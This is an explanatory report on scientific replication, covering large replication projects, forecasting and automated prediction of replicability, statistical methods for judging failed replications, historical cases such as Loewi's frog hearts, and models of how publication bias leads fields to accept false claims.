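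Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared. When the teams had both data and code, they reproduced 77% of papers precisely and 91% at least approximately. When they had to rebuild the dataset, those rates fell to 11% and 38%. Many of those failures may reflect thin descriptions of methods more than wrong results. Careful researchers may also be more willing to share, so requiring everyone to share might not bring all papers up to the 91% rate. The most common problem, affecting three papers in four, was that the authors' data were not available at all, so an outsider could not have begun to check the numbers.

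### Cancer cells and classic experiments

Findings also fail to replicate outside social science. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington and colleagues, 2021) reported the main results of a large project that repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells. Fewer than half of the results held up, according to The New York Times. In social science, a finding may fail to replicate because people's habits and politics have changed since the original study. Changing attitudes can't explain the failures in cancer biology, though differences between laboratories' animals and cells might.

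Famous findings are not much more likely to replicate. In an earlier project, Nosek and others repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original result in 39%. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) report on well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making, half of which had been cited more than a thousand times. Students at the University of Hong Kong carried out the replications, with at least 95% power to detect the original effect. Sixteen of the 28 replications succeeded (57%). With so few studies, the true rate for famous findings could be well above or below SCORE's, but years of citation had plainly not filtered out findings that fail to replicate.

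### Could forecasts replace replications?

Replications are slow and expensive. If experts could read a paper and tell whether it would replicate, most of the repeating would be unnecessary.

Two SCORE teams asked people to predict whether findings would replicate. One, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim before giving their estimates. The other, Replication Markets, ran surveys and let participants trade assets that paid out if a study replicated, so the price served as a forecast. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the forecasts with the results of 37 replications. The Center for Open Science's summary gives success rates of 76% and 78%, but those come from the best-performing way of scoring each team's forecasts. The median was 73% for the markets and 68% for the discussion groups.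 Tossing a coin would get about 50%, so the forecasters did better than chance, though with 37 cases the margin of error is around 14 points either way.

Forecasters also tend to be too optimistic. In the study of 28 classic experiments, the market forecast a replication rate of 70% and a survey of the same participants forecast 65%, but the actual rate was 57%. A statistical formula that estimates each result's chance of replicating may do as well as a market. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares the two on 70 studies using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. The formula scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220.

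Computers did worse at first. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) built three AI systems for SCORE and trained them to predict human experts' judgements. The systems learned roughly how those judgements were distributed but could not distinguish claims that replicate from those that don't.

Newer systems have improved quickly. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) had ten teams assess 132 claims by any automated method, and none beat a constant guess of 50%. The Center reports that all 15 teams beat it in the second of the competition's three rounds. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* also reports how often a system scored a claim that replicated higher than one that did not. The median was 53% in the first round and 66% in the second. The human forecasters in SCORE managed 76%, on a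 different set of claims. Models must consistently score below 0.20 before the Center will call automated prediction a workable way to evaluate research. The markets and the formula in the 70-study comparison also missed that threshold.

Reproducibility and robustness correlate only weakly with replicability, so they are poor guides to it. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* also compares the three checks with other possible signs of credibility and reports a median absolute correlation of 0.08. Predictions by people and machines were more accurate, with a median correlation of 0.23 with the actual outcomes.

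A forecast that is right 73% of the time can still be worth having. The school would gain $10,000 from walks that help and lose $10,000 on walks that don't. If a panel of forecasters is right 73% of the time about walking, whether or not walks help, the school's expected gain from following the panel is (0.64 × 0.73 − 0.36 × 0.27) × $10,000, or $3,700, which is $900 more than it would expect without the panel. The replication was worth $2,140 to the school but cost $15,000. If the forecast costs almost nothing, it is the better buy unless at least 13 schools split the cost of the replication.

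So asking a good panel may be the sensible choice for a claim that affects few people. If a claim affects many, the panel can help decide whether to test it first. But we know that the panel was right 73% of the time only because other researchers ran the replications. The automated systems also depend on replications. Before the second round of its competition, the Center gave the teams the first round's replication outcomes to learn from.

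## What a failed replication does and does not show

Forecasters and automated systems try to predict whether a replication will fail, but a failure can mean different things. A laboratory may find no benefit from walking because there is none, or because it tested too few students to detect one. So a failed replication alone does not prove that a finding does not replicate. Proving that takes replications precise enough to rule out an effect of the size claimed.

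### Why a replication can fail

Suppose a laboratory repeats the walking study and finds no benefit. Nosek and Errington discuss several things that might have happened:

- The original result was a false positive. Walking does nothing for memory, and the first 40 walkers happened to remember more than the 40 sitters.
- The new result is a false negative. Walking helps, but this time chance favoured the sitters.
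- The replication was faulty. Perhaps the new list was so easy that nearly everyone remembered all 30 words, which left no room for a walk to help.
- The replication crossed a boundary condition. Walking helps, but only in some circumstance that held in the first laboratory and not in the second, such as cool weather.

These explanations predict different results in the next study. If chance hid the benefit, a larger replication should find it. If the list was too easy, a harder one should bring the benefit back. If the weather mattered, testing on a cool day should bring it back. If walking does nothing, none of these changes will reveal a benefit.

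Nosek and Errington point out that nobody can ever be certain that the original finding was a false positive, because there may always be some condition that no one has recreated. Researchers reach that conclusion by showing that the other explanations are implausible. The easiest explanation to address is that the replication failed by chance, because the probability of that can be calculated.

### Small replications

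The psychologist gave her claim a 64% chance of being true, and a failed replication with 80% power lowered that to 27%. A failed replication with only 21 students in each group would have lowered it much less. If walking really adds two words, a study of that size has about 35% power, so it will miss the benefit about 65% of the time. If walking does nothing, the study will find no benefit 95% of the time. The failure is therefore only about 1.5 times as probable if she is wrong as if she is right. It multiplies the odds on her claim by 0.65/0.95, or 0.68, which takes them from 16 to 9 down to about 11 to 9, so she should still give the claim a 55% chance.

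| Power of the replication | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 55% | 93% |
| 80% | 27% | 97% |
| 99% | 2% | 97% |

Low power weakens the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a success. Four failures in a row at 35% power would lower her belief to 28%, about the same level as after a single failure at 80% power. The four studies would need 168 students in total, compared with 128 for the single study.

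Researchers can run a weak replication without realising it. Uri Simonsohn's *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (2013) describes a common way of choosing a sample size. The replicators assume that the original estimate is correct, say an effect of 0.73 standard deviations, and recruit enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect that large, which takes about 41 per group. But published effects tend to be inflated, and if the true effect is half the published one, 41 per group gives a power of only about 37%. A failure to replicate would then be very weak evidence against the effect, even though the replicators would believe it was strong.

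### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Even a large study cannot show that an effect is exactly zero, because its data always fit a range of values. Researchers can instead set a threshold close to zero and test whether the data confidently place the effect below it, as Simonsohn (2015) explains in *Accepting the Null*.

An **equivalence test** does this formally. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose a school would not rearrange lessons for a gain or loss of less than one word. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out both a benefit and a harm of one word or more. With a 5% risk of error for each of the two tests, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and 1.

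Suppose two laboratories both find a gap of a tenth of a word. With 150 students per group, the 90% interval runs from −0.7 to 0.9 words, so the study passes the test and the school can drop the idea of walks. With 21 per group, the interval runs from −2.0 to 2.2, so the study fails the test and can't even rule out the two words that the psychologist claimed. An ordinary significance test gives "no significant effect" for both laboratories, so that result alone is a poor reason to call a finding wrong.

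Choosing the line is difficult. Simonsohn cites a World Bank study of whether teaching migrants about money changes how often they send it home. The study's interval ran from a 4.3% decrease to a 2.5% increase, which the researchers called a fairly precise zero. Economists can often say what size of effect would matter to a policy, but psychologists testing a theory often can't set such a threshold, because even a tiny effect might interest them. Drawing the line very close to zero doesn't help much, because it takes about 1,500 people per group to get an interval that fits within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero.

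### Small telescopes

Simonsohn's own solution, in *Small telescopes* (2015), is to ask whether the replication is consistent with an effect that the original study was big enough to detect. The title compares a study to a telescope. If one astronomer reports a planet and another sees nothing there through a much better telescope, a planet too faint for either telescope might still exist, but the first astronomer could not have seen it.

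Suppose an original study had 20 people per group and reported an effect of 0.7 standard deviations. Simonsohn sets the threshold at the effect the original study had 33% power to detect, about 0.5 here. The study would have missed any smaller effect more than two-thirds of the time.

Now someone repeats the study and finds an effect of 0.05. If the replication also has 20 people per group, the upper end of its 90% interval is about 0.57. An effect of 0.5 is still possible, so the replication is inconclusive. If it has 50 per group, the upper end is about 0.38, so any effect that remains plausible is one the original researchers had little chance of detecting. Their study is then no longer a good reason to believe in the effect.

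The smaller replication is inconclusive even though it rules out the published 0.7. With 20 people per group, an estimate has to be at least 0.64 to be significant, so ruling out 0.7 may show only that the published estimate was inflated. In this report, ruling out an effect "of the size claimed" therefore means ruling out any effect the original study could reasonably have detected, or some smaller effect chosen in advance.

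The method also gives a simple rule for planning a replication. In *The 90x75x50 heuristic* (2016), Simonsohn recommends using 2.5 times as many participants as the original. In the example, that means 50 per group, and the replication rules out an effect of 0.5 whenever it finds one smaller than about 0.16. If there is no effect, a replication of that size will rule out 0.5 about 80% of the time, and one with 3.5 times the original sample will do so nearly 90% of the time. With only 20 per group, the replication would have to find an effect slightly below zero, which happens about 45% of the time if there is no effect. So when a small study reports a false finding, a replication of the same size will be inconclusive more often than not.

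A replication that passes this test can discredit the original evidence without showing that the effect is absent. The blog post *Uri Simonsohn's Small Telescopes* (2020) separates two claims that a scientific paper usually makes: that something is probably true, and that the paper's data are evidence for it. The second is much easier to refute. If the 50-per-group study finds an effect of 0.05, people might still have other reasons to believe in a small effect, but they should stop citing the original experiment.

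A Bayesian method by Verhagen and Wagenmakers judges replications differently from Simonsohn's small-telescopes method. It tests whether the replication's result fits better with no effect or with the effect someone would expect after reading the original study. Simonsohn applied both methods to the project that repeated 100 psychology studies, and they mostly agreed. One exception was an original study of 99 people that reported an enormous effect of 2.14. The replication had 14 participants and found an effect of 0.26, with an interval reaching 1.14. This is strong evidence for no effect under the Bayesian method, because 0.26 is so far from what the original led people to expect. It is inconclusive under the small-telescopes method, because the replication can't rule out an effect of 1.14, which the original study would almost certainly have detected.

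The methods can also disagree the other way. Simonsohn imagines an original study of 40 people that found an effect of 0.7 and a replication with 5,000 that finds 0.1. By his method the original finding fails to replicate, because a study of 40 people could not have detected an effect of 0.1. By the Bayesian method the replication is evidence for an effect, because 0.1 is clearly above zero and the original study was too small to give much reason to expect a particular size. Both conclusions seem right, because the methods test different things. There is a small effect, and the original study was not evidence of it. Simonsohn prefers his own method but calls the choice a matter of taste.

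### Otto Loewi's frogs

Statistics can make chance an implausible explanation for a failed replication. But even a large sample can't correct for testing every subject under the wrong conditions, as physiologists found when they tried to repeat Loewi's experiment.

The idea that nerves act on muscles by releasing chemicals was nearly twenty years old in 1921, and most physiologists had stopped taking it seriously. According to the biographical entry *Loewi, Otto*, Loewi said he dreamed of a way to test it, couldn't read the notes he had made, and dreamed of it again the next night. He removed the hearts of two frogs, leaving the nerves attached to only one, and filled a tube connected to each heart with salt solution. He stimulated the first heart's vagus nerve for a few minutes, which slowed its beat, and then moved its solution to the second heart. The second heart slowed too. When he stimulated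 the nerve that makes the heart beat faster and moved the solution again, the second heart sped up. Only liquid had passed between the hearts, so the liquid had to contain something that carried the signal.

A physiologist who abandoned the claim in 1922, after several failed repetitions that nobody could explain, would have reasoned sensibly and been wrong.

Nosek and Errington write that the importance of the season emerged "much later", but *Loewi, Otto* gives an earlier date. In 1924, in his third paper on the subject, Loewi wrote that the second heart had to be responsive enough, which could depend on the species of frog and the time of year. Two years later he was invited to demonstrate the experiment to an international congress in Stockholm, and it worked.

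The reason took longer to work out. The chemical was acetylcholine, which an enzyme in the heart quickly destroys. *Minding the gap*, a history of the discovery, explains that the season mattered largely because temperature affects how fast acetylcholine breaks down. Species mattered too, and *Loewi, Otto* cites an explanation that Loewi's Hungarian frogs had unusually little of the enzyme, so the acetylcholine lasted long enough to reach the second heart. *Minding the gap* suggests instead that the frogs contained eserine, a drug that blocks the enzyme, but this seems less likely because eserine comes from a plant.

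Loewi and his colleague Ernst Navratil reported in 1926 that eserine protects acetylcholine from the enzyme. This made it possible to test the explanation for past failures. If acetylcholine had been present but had disappeared too fast to be detected, adding eserine should reveal it in tissues where earlier experiments had found nothing. The British physiologist Henry Dale and others used eserine this way and detected chemical transmission in warm-blooded animals, and in parts of the nervous system where Loewi had doubted that it occurred.

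### Hidden moderators

A moderator is a circumstance that changes the size of an effect, and a hidden moderator is one that nobody has identified. After any failed replication, the original researcher can suggest that a hidden moderator caused it. This is sometimes correct, as it was with Loewi's frogs, but the same suggestion can also protect a false claim.

A theory can survive a failed prediction if its supporters add an assumption that accounts for the failure. *Making Replication Mainstream* (Zwaan, Etz and colleagues, 2017) uses a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos to separate good uses of such assumptions from bad ones. If the assumption leads to new predictions that come true, as with eserine, the research is progressive. If every failure needs another assumption and none of them predicts anything, it is degenerative. The psychologist Paul Meehl called this second pattern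 "strategic retreat", and he expected scientists to lose patience with it at different points. Nosek and Errington describe how the claim then applies to fewer and fewer conditions until it no longer matters whether it is true.

Suppose the psychologist says that the second laboratory's students walked on a hot day and that heat cancels the benefit. Because she has named a condition, a laboratory can test her explanation, and the result could prove her wrong. It could compare walkers with sitters in cool weather and again in hot weather, and the benefit should appear only in the cool. The laboratory would need about 500 students to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a two-word benefit and none, which is four times as many as it would need to detect the benefit itself. If she says only that something about the other laboratory must have been different, no result could count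 against her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a defence of the first kind, made for the Mozart effect. When other researchers failed to find that listening to Mozart improved spatial ability, Frances Rauscher, who had first reported the effect, replied that they had measured the wrong ability. Her claim was about tasks that involve imagining objects in space over time, and some of the later studies had tested whether people recognised shapes. She replied after the failures, which is a reason for some suspicion, but she told other researchers exactly which task to use next.

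A vague defence also weakens the claim it is meant to protect, which people who use it tend to overlook. Suppose the psychologist thinks that, even if walking works, there is a 50% chance that some unknown circumstance will cancel the benefit in any given place. A replication with 80% power then has only a 42.5% chance of success if her claim is true (half of 80% plus half of 5%). A failure now lowers her belief from 64% to 52%, rather than to 27%. But her claim is now only that walking helps in about half of all places, and a school cannot tell which half it is in. The chance that walks will help at that school is therefore half of 52%, or 26%, almost the same as the 27% without the defence.

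About nine in ten of the claims in SCORE's papers were statistically significant. If small differences between laboratories so often made effects disappear, the original researchers should have lost effects too whenever they changed rooms or assistants, and they should have reported many failures. For this explanation to hold, either the effects were much more stable in the original laboratories than anywhere else, or many of the failures were never published.

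If hidden moderators explain why replications fail, the replications closest to their originals should succeed most often. Gilbert and colleagues complained that some of the 100 psychology replications had differed badly from the originals. *Evaluating Replications* (Simonsohn, 2016) describes one case in which the original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. The replicators answered that the original authors had approved three of the six studies that Gilbert's group singled out, and that independent ratings of how closely each replication resembled its original did not predict which ones succeeded.

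That is good evidence that obvious differences did not cause most of the failures, but weaker evidence about differences that nobody thought to rate. In 1922, a panel judging how closely an experiment resembled Loewi's would probably have given the top rating to one that used summer frogs.

The best protection against empty defences of a finding is to ask researchers to say before the replication which differences would matter. Zwaan and colleagues would call a study in Florida a direct replication of one in Michigan unless there was already a theoretical reason to expect the two groups of students to differ. The original authors who reviewed SCORE's replication plans could object at that stage to differences such as the weather. An author who didn't object then may still be right about the weather, but others have less reason to believe her.

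### The experimenter's regress

Calling a replication faulty can also lead to a circular argument, a problem the sociologist Harry Collins described in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a thermometer. Testing a thermometer's accuracy requires a liquid of known temperature, but knowing that temperature requires an accurate thermometer.

Collins argued that experiments have the same problem, which he called the **experimenter's regress**. Scientists judge whether an experiment was done properly by whether it gives the correct result, and they learn the correct result from experiments done properly. This works when a student measures the boiling point of water, because the answer is already known. When the answer is in dispute, people who believe in an effect will decide that a failed replication was badly done, and people who doubt the effect will decide that the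 replication was fine. Believers can always suspect that the replicators missed a detail or lacked a skill, because published methods are incomplete and some experimental skill is hard to put into words. The two sides can disagree about any further replication in the same way, so Collins concluded that more experiments can't settle a deep dispute of this kind, and that careers and reputations help decide which side wins.

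Collins's strongest critic, the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin, replied that scientists can check an experiment in ways that do not depend on the disputed result, such as testing the instruments on something already understood and eliminating known sources of error. Loewi's experiment is easy to check this way. Physiologists already knew that acetylcholine slows the heart, so they could put some directly on the second heart. If the heart did not slow, it could not have responded to anything the nerve released, and the experiment was not a fair test. Even someone who doubts Loewi's theory can accept this check. Franklin also thought that Collins had confused the difficulty of doing an experiment well, which may take years of practice, with the difficulty of showing that someone has done it well, which may be slight.

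Uljana Feest answers that researchers make progress through these arguments. She agrees with Collins that researchers often cannot tell at first whether a study is a proper replication, but she thinks this is because of unstated assumptions, which further experiments bring into the open. Few people had asked which spatial abilities the Mozart effect was supposed to improve until replications failed, and researchers could then test the answer.

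Earp and Trafimow show why even a doubtful replication counts as evidence. They imagine an admirer of the original researcher who thinks her result is 50 times more likely to be true than false. He distrusts the people who try to repeat it, so each failure lowers those odds by only 20% to 50%. After ten failures the odds are about 0.54 to 1, and his confidence in the result has fallen from 98% to 35%. No single failure persuaded him, and he never had to decide which replications were done properly.

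This calculation multiplies the effects of the ten failures together, which is correct only if they do not share a fault. If all ten laboratories used summer frogs, they all made the same mistake, and the tenth failure adds very little to the first. Failures are far more persuasive when they come from laboratories that worked in different seasons, with different equipment and staff, and most persuasive when people who believe the original finding carried out some of the replications.

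So Collins seems right that a replication alone can't force a determined believer to change his mind, but wrong to think that there are then no other reasons to weigh. The regress is most serious in young fields, where people don't yet know enough about an effect to design independent checks.

### Three verdicts

A replication project that counts only successes and failures does not distinguish weak failures from strong ones. Simonsohn criticizes the reporting of the 100 psychology studies for this. The replicators wrote that about 40 had replicated, and readers took this to mean that the other 60 were wrong. By his analysis, about 40 replicated, about 30 failed and about 30 were inconclusive. He uses "failed" only when the data support the absence of a detectable effect, which is what this report calls *shown not to replicate*.

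An attempt to repeat a finding can therefore lead to one of three verdicts: the finding replicates, it has been shown not to replicate, or the question is undetermined. The table applies these verdicts to the walking study. With 40 students per group, that study had a one-in-three chance of detecting a benefit of about 1.4 words, so a replication has to rule out a benefit of that size to show that the finding does not replicate.

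| Students per group | Gap found (words) | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.8 | 1.0 to 2.6 | Replicates |
| 150 | 0.1 | −0.7 to 0.9 | Shown not to replicate |
| 21 | 0.1 | −2.0 to 2.2 | Undetermined |
| 500 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 | Depends on the claim |

The last laboratory found a real benefit that was too small for the original study to have detected. *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling*, which extends Simonsohn's method, allows for such cases by describing some results as mixed. It seems clearer to judge each claim separately. The finding that walking helps at all has replicated, but the finding that it adds about two words has been shown not to replicate.

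A verdict also applies only to the conditions tested. Loewi's result replicates in winter frogs but often fails to in summer frogs, and both facts turned out to be useful. A verdict can change too, since a bigger study can settle an undetermined finding.

Simonsohn counted 25 of the 100 psychology findings as shown not to replicate under the small-telescopes method, and about 37 under the Bayesian method. Only those failures give other researchers a good reason to stop building on a result. The roughly 30 inconclusive replications also took time and money but left the original questions open.

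## What a field believes when failures go unreported

A failed replication can lower the psychologist's confidence in her claim only if she hears about it. Most researchers know their subject mainly through published papers. If failures are seldom published, researchers across a field can respond sensibly to the evidence they see and still come to believe something false. It is usually hard to find out how many failures are missing because most fields keep no list of unpublished studies, though drug trials in the United States are an exception.

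### Antidepressants in the journals and at the FDA

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), say in advance how it will analyse them, and submit the results, whatever they are. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for each trial.

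| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither positive nor clearly negative | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have counted 48 successes out of 51, or 94%, while the FDA counted 38 out of 74, or 51%. All 11 papers that contradicted the FDA highlighted another result as if it were the main one, and nine left out the outcome the company had originally promised to report.

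The drugs do work better than a placebo. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, so selective publication exaggerated the benefit by about a third. That matters to a doctor weighing a modest benefit against side effects, but it is a less serious error than believing that an ineffective drug works.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had withheld the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. Both are plausible. *The role of results in deciding to publish* surveyed authors, reviewers and editors, and found that all three groups were more willing to endorse publication when a study's results were significant.

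### How a claim becomes a fact

Could the same habits lead a field to accept a claim that is entirely false? Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, built a mathematical model to find out. It follows a single claim through repeated rounds of testing:

1. The claim is either true or false, and the field begins with some degree of belief in it, say 50%.
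2. A team tests the claim. The test has a fixed false-positive rate and a fixed power, say 5% and 80%.
3. If the result is positive, the team publishes it. If it is negative, the team publishes it only some of the time.
4. Readers update their belief by Bayes' rule, as though every result reached print.
5. Other teams repeat the process until belief rises high enough for the field to accept the claim as a fact, or falls low enough for the field to discard it.

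Nissen and colleagues call the acceptance of a claim "canonization". Once it happens, researchers take the claim for granted in new papers, textbooks present it without alternatives, and journal editors lose interest in further tests of it.

If studies have a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, each published success multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16, as in the psychologist's replication, and each published failure divides them by 4.75. It therefore takes about 1.78 failures to cancel one success, since 4.75 to the power of 1.78 is about 16.

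Now suppose that the claim is false and that 1,000 teams test it. About 50 get a positive result by chance and publish it. The other 950 get a negative result. To cancel the 50 successes, 89 of those failures have to appear (50 × 1.78), which is 9.4% of them. In general, belief in a false claim stays level on average when the share of negative results that reach print is

(false-positive rate × ln 16) / ((1 − false-positive rate) × ln 4.75) = (0.05 × 2.77) / (0.95 × 1.56) = 0.094

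where ln is the natural logarithm, which turns multiplying odds into adding. If less than about 9% of the failures appear, the average new paper makes readers more confident in a claim that is false. More research then makes matters worse.

Journals reported 3 of the 24 negative antidepressant trials as negative (12.5%) and nearly all of the positive ones. Those rates would clear this threshold if journals hadn't also reported five negative trials as positive, which the model leaves out. If 1,000 teams tested a false claim and journals treated their results the same way, about 247 papers would report success and 119 would report failure. It would take 439 failures to cancel that many successes, so the field's belief in the claim would rise quickly. Twenty-four trials of drugs that do work are weak evidence of what happens to false claims, but they suggest that reporting a failure as a success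 can do more damage than hiding it.

### When the real error rate is higher than 5%

A researcher can also produce too many false positives without hiding a whole study. Suppose she measures memory in four unrelated ways and reports whichever one shows a benefit. If walking does nothing, each measure has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. This is an example of **p-hacking**, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that reaches significance.

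If the real false-positive rate is 20% but readers still assume 5%, 1,000 tests of a false claim produce 200 positive results, and readers multiply the odds that the claim is true by 16 for each one. Cancelling them out takes 356 published negative results. Only 800 teams got a negative result, so the share of negative results that must be published rises from 9% to 44%.

Even publishing every result may not stop a field from accepting false claims. Nissen and colleagues give the example of a false-positive rate that is really 25% but that readers take to be 5%. In their model, even if every result is published and the field requires 99.9% confidence before accepting a claim, roughly one in eight false claims is still accepted as true.

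### Luck and stricter standards

The 9% figure describes which way belief moves on average, but a particular false claim can still be accepted by chance. The table gives the probability that a field accepts a false claim under the model when belief starts at 50%, the false-positive rate is an uninflated 5%, and power is 80%.

| Negative results that reach print | Field accepts claims at 90% confidence | Field accepts claims at 99.9% confidence |
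|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73% | about 90% |
| 10% | 49% | about 40% |
| 30% | 19% | less than 3% |
| 100% | 5% | less than 0.1% |

At the 90% standard, one published success is enough, because it raises belief from 50% to 94%. A false claim can therefore be accepted after a single false positive, even when belief drifts the right way. This is why Nissen and colleagues report worse results than the 9% figure suggests. They find that fields accept many false claims when less than about 20% or 30% of negative results are published, depending on the standard. With 60% power, they put the threshold at about 20%, whereas the drift calculation gives 15%.

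Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim works well when at least 30% of failures are published, but it makes the problem worse when only 5% are. Under a stricter standard, researchers read more papers before deciding, and if those papers are misleading on average, reading more of them makes the wrong answer more certain.

In the model, a field rarely discards a true claim unless it doubted the claim to begin with, even when every failure is published. Publication bias makes this mistake even less likely because it only ever raises belief in a claim.

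How much of this applies to real science depends on the model's assumptions, and several of them make it too pessimistic. Readers in the model never suspect that results are missing, and researchers never abandon a claim because its results keep conflicting, as they may in reality. The model also requires as much evidence to discard a claim as to accept it, while many scientists would drop a claim more readily than they would call it a fact. Finally, it allows a result to be only positive or negative. In reality, if walking had no effect, some laboratories would find by chance that it helps and others that it harms. Both results would be publishable, and anyone who compared them would notice the contradiction. But the model also assumes 80% power and, in its basic form, no p-hacking, which is optimistic for many fields.

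The basic model's results also depend heavily on the assumption that a failure is equally hard to publish whether people doubt the claim or take it for granted. In practice, editors may find a failure more interesting when it contradicts something everyone believes. For example, evolutionary biologists once proposed that animals with more symmetrical bodies are more attractive to mates. The first papers all reported strong links, and papers that found no link became more common only once the idea was established.

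Nissen and colleagues therefore let the chance of publishing a failure rise in step with belief in the claim, from a minimum to 100% when everyone accepts it. With a minimum of 5%, the chance of accepting a false claim at the 90% standard falls from 73% to about 12%. So a journal that can print only a few failures should choose those that contradict widely believed claims. This result is also a reason to value some failed replications above successful ones, since a success would probably have been published anyway.

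### Genes for depression

Early research on the genetics of depression concentrated on "candidate genes", which researchers chose based on what they knew about the illness's biology and the drugs that treat it. The review *Major Depressive Disorder* counts more than 1,500 studies of over 200 such genes, with conflicting results. Most of the studies were too small to detect the slight effects that single genes have. If no candidate gene mattered and each study had run one valid test at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 75 of the 1,500 would still have found a link by chance. Studies that tried several genes, or several definitions of depression, had more chances to find one.

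*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people to test the 18 genes that researchers had studied most for depression, each at least ten times. Its preregistered analyses found no clear evidence that any of the usual variants of these genes affects depression, whether defined as a lifetime diagnosis, current severity or repeated episodes. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes.

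Border and colleagues also tested the most natural hidden moderator, which is that a gene might matter only in people who have suffered hardships such as childhood abuse or poverty. They found no such effect. They could not explain the results by errors in measuring depression either.

Samples this large can rule out effects far smaller than those in the original papers, so the candidate-gene findings have been shown not to replicate. Matthew Keller, the study's senior author, says in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) that depression is still heritable, but through a great many variants, each with a tiny effect.

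Unreported failures probably helped keep these hypotheses alive, but Border and colleagues did not count unpublished studies, and small samples and flexible analysis could have produced much of the same literature. Some failures were published, or the results would not have conflicted. Still, the case shows that hundreds of papers can accumulate around ideas for which a sufficiently large test finds no support. The failures were also useful, because an expert panel at the US National Institute of Mental Health recommended giving up on candidate genes, and researchers turned to scans of the whole genome in very large samples, which have produced links that do replicate.

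### A case for leaving results in the drawer

De Winter and Happee (2013), in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective*, argue that readers can learn more per paper when journals publish selectively than when they publish everything. Reading takes time, and a journal full of studies that confirm what readers already know would waste much of it.

In one simulation, researchers measured an effect whose true size was 0.3, with 50 people in each study. One policy published every study, and the other published a study only if its result differed significantly from the average of everything published so far. The selective literature looked chaotic, because a paper that reported too large an effect tended to be followed by one that reported too small an effect, but its average settled quickly. After 40 papers, that average was typically off by 0.017, while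 the complete literature needed 68 papers to get that close.

Selection in the simulation differs from that in the antidepressant trials because the simulated journals favour results that contradict the consensus, including findings of no effect once the field believes there is an effect. When de Winter and Happee had the journals favour results that differ from zero instead, the published average stuck at about 0.4 and never came down to 0.3. They conclude that their argument depends on science correcting itself, which many fields probably do not do, and write that they "do not encourage selective publication".

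van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014), in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*, reply that counting papers ignores the cost of the studies behind them. To fill 40 places in the selective literature, researchers had to run about 704 studies and throw most of them away. That is some 35,000 participants, compared with 3,400 for the 68 studies that would have given an equally accurate answer if all of them had appeared. Unless reading a paper is much more expensive than running a study, this seems decisive.

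The gap is wider when there is no effect. Van Assen and colleagues simulated a field that stops working on an effect once the published evidence shows it is smaller than 0.2. If every study is published, the field stops after about four studies. Under selective publication, it stops after about eight papers, and researchers have to run 114 studies to produce them.

They also point out that when a literature is made up of surprising results, an effect looks as if it varies from place to place, even when it is the same everywhere. Researchers may then spend years looking for a circumstance that explains the differences, and some of these hidden moderators may only be artifacts of which results were published.

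Another argument for publishing selectively comes from a model by McElreath and Smaldino, in which scientists choose among many hypotheses and judge each by its published successes minus its published failures. Nissen and colleagues object that this tally loses information. Suppose that tests have 30% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If a claim has no successes and one failure, its tally is −1 and the odds that it is true fall by about a quarter. Three successes and four failures give the same tally but raise the odds about 64-fold, because successes are unlikely by chance and failures are common even for true claims. Hiding some failures can help people who look only at the tally, but they would do better to weigh successes and failures separately.

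### Readers who know what is missing

Readers in the Nissen model never allow for publication bias. *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists* (Heesen and Bright, 2025) shows that a scientist who knows how journals select results can correct for the bias and, given enough papers, arrive at the truth.

In the walking study, the psychologist reported a gap of 2 words, just above the 1.8 or so that her study needed for significance. A reader who assumes that every study is published would think this result about 12 times as probable if walking adds two words as it would be if walking does nothing. But if only significant results are published, the published studies would all show gaps of at least 1.8 words even if walking did nothing, and many would be close to 2. A reader who takes this into account would get a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, so the result is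 practically no evidence about whether walking helps. A published gap of 4 words would still be strong evidence that it does, with a likelihood ratio of about 150.

Such a reader may not even want the missing studies. Heesen and Bright prove that if reading each study takes any effort at all, she is better off in some situations seeing only the significant ones. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that getting information takes no effort. These situations are rather special, though, because she has to care only about the direction of an effect, and the journals have to set a very demanding threshold for significance.

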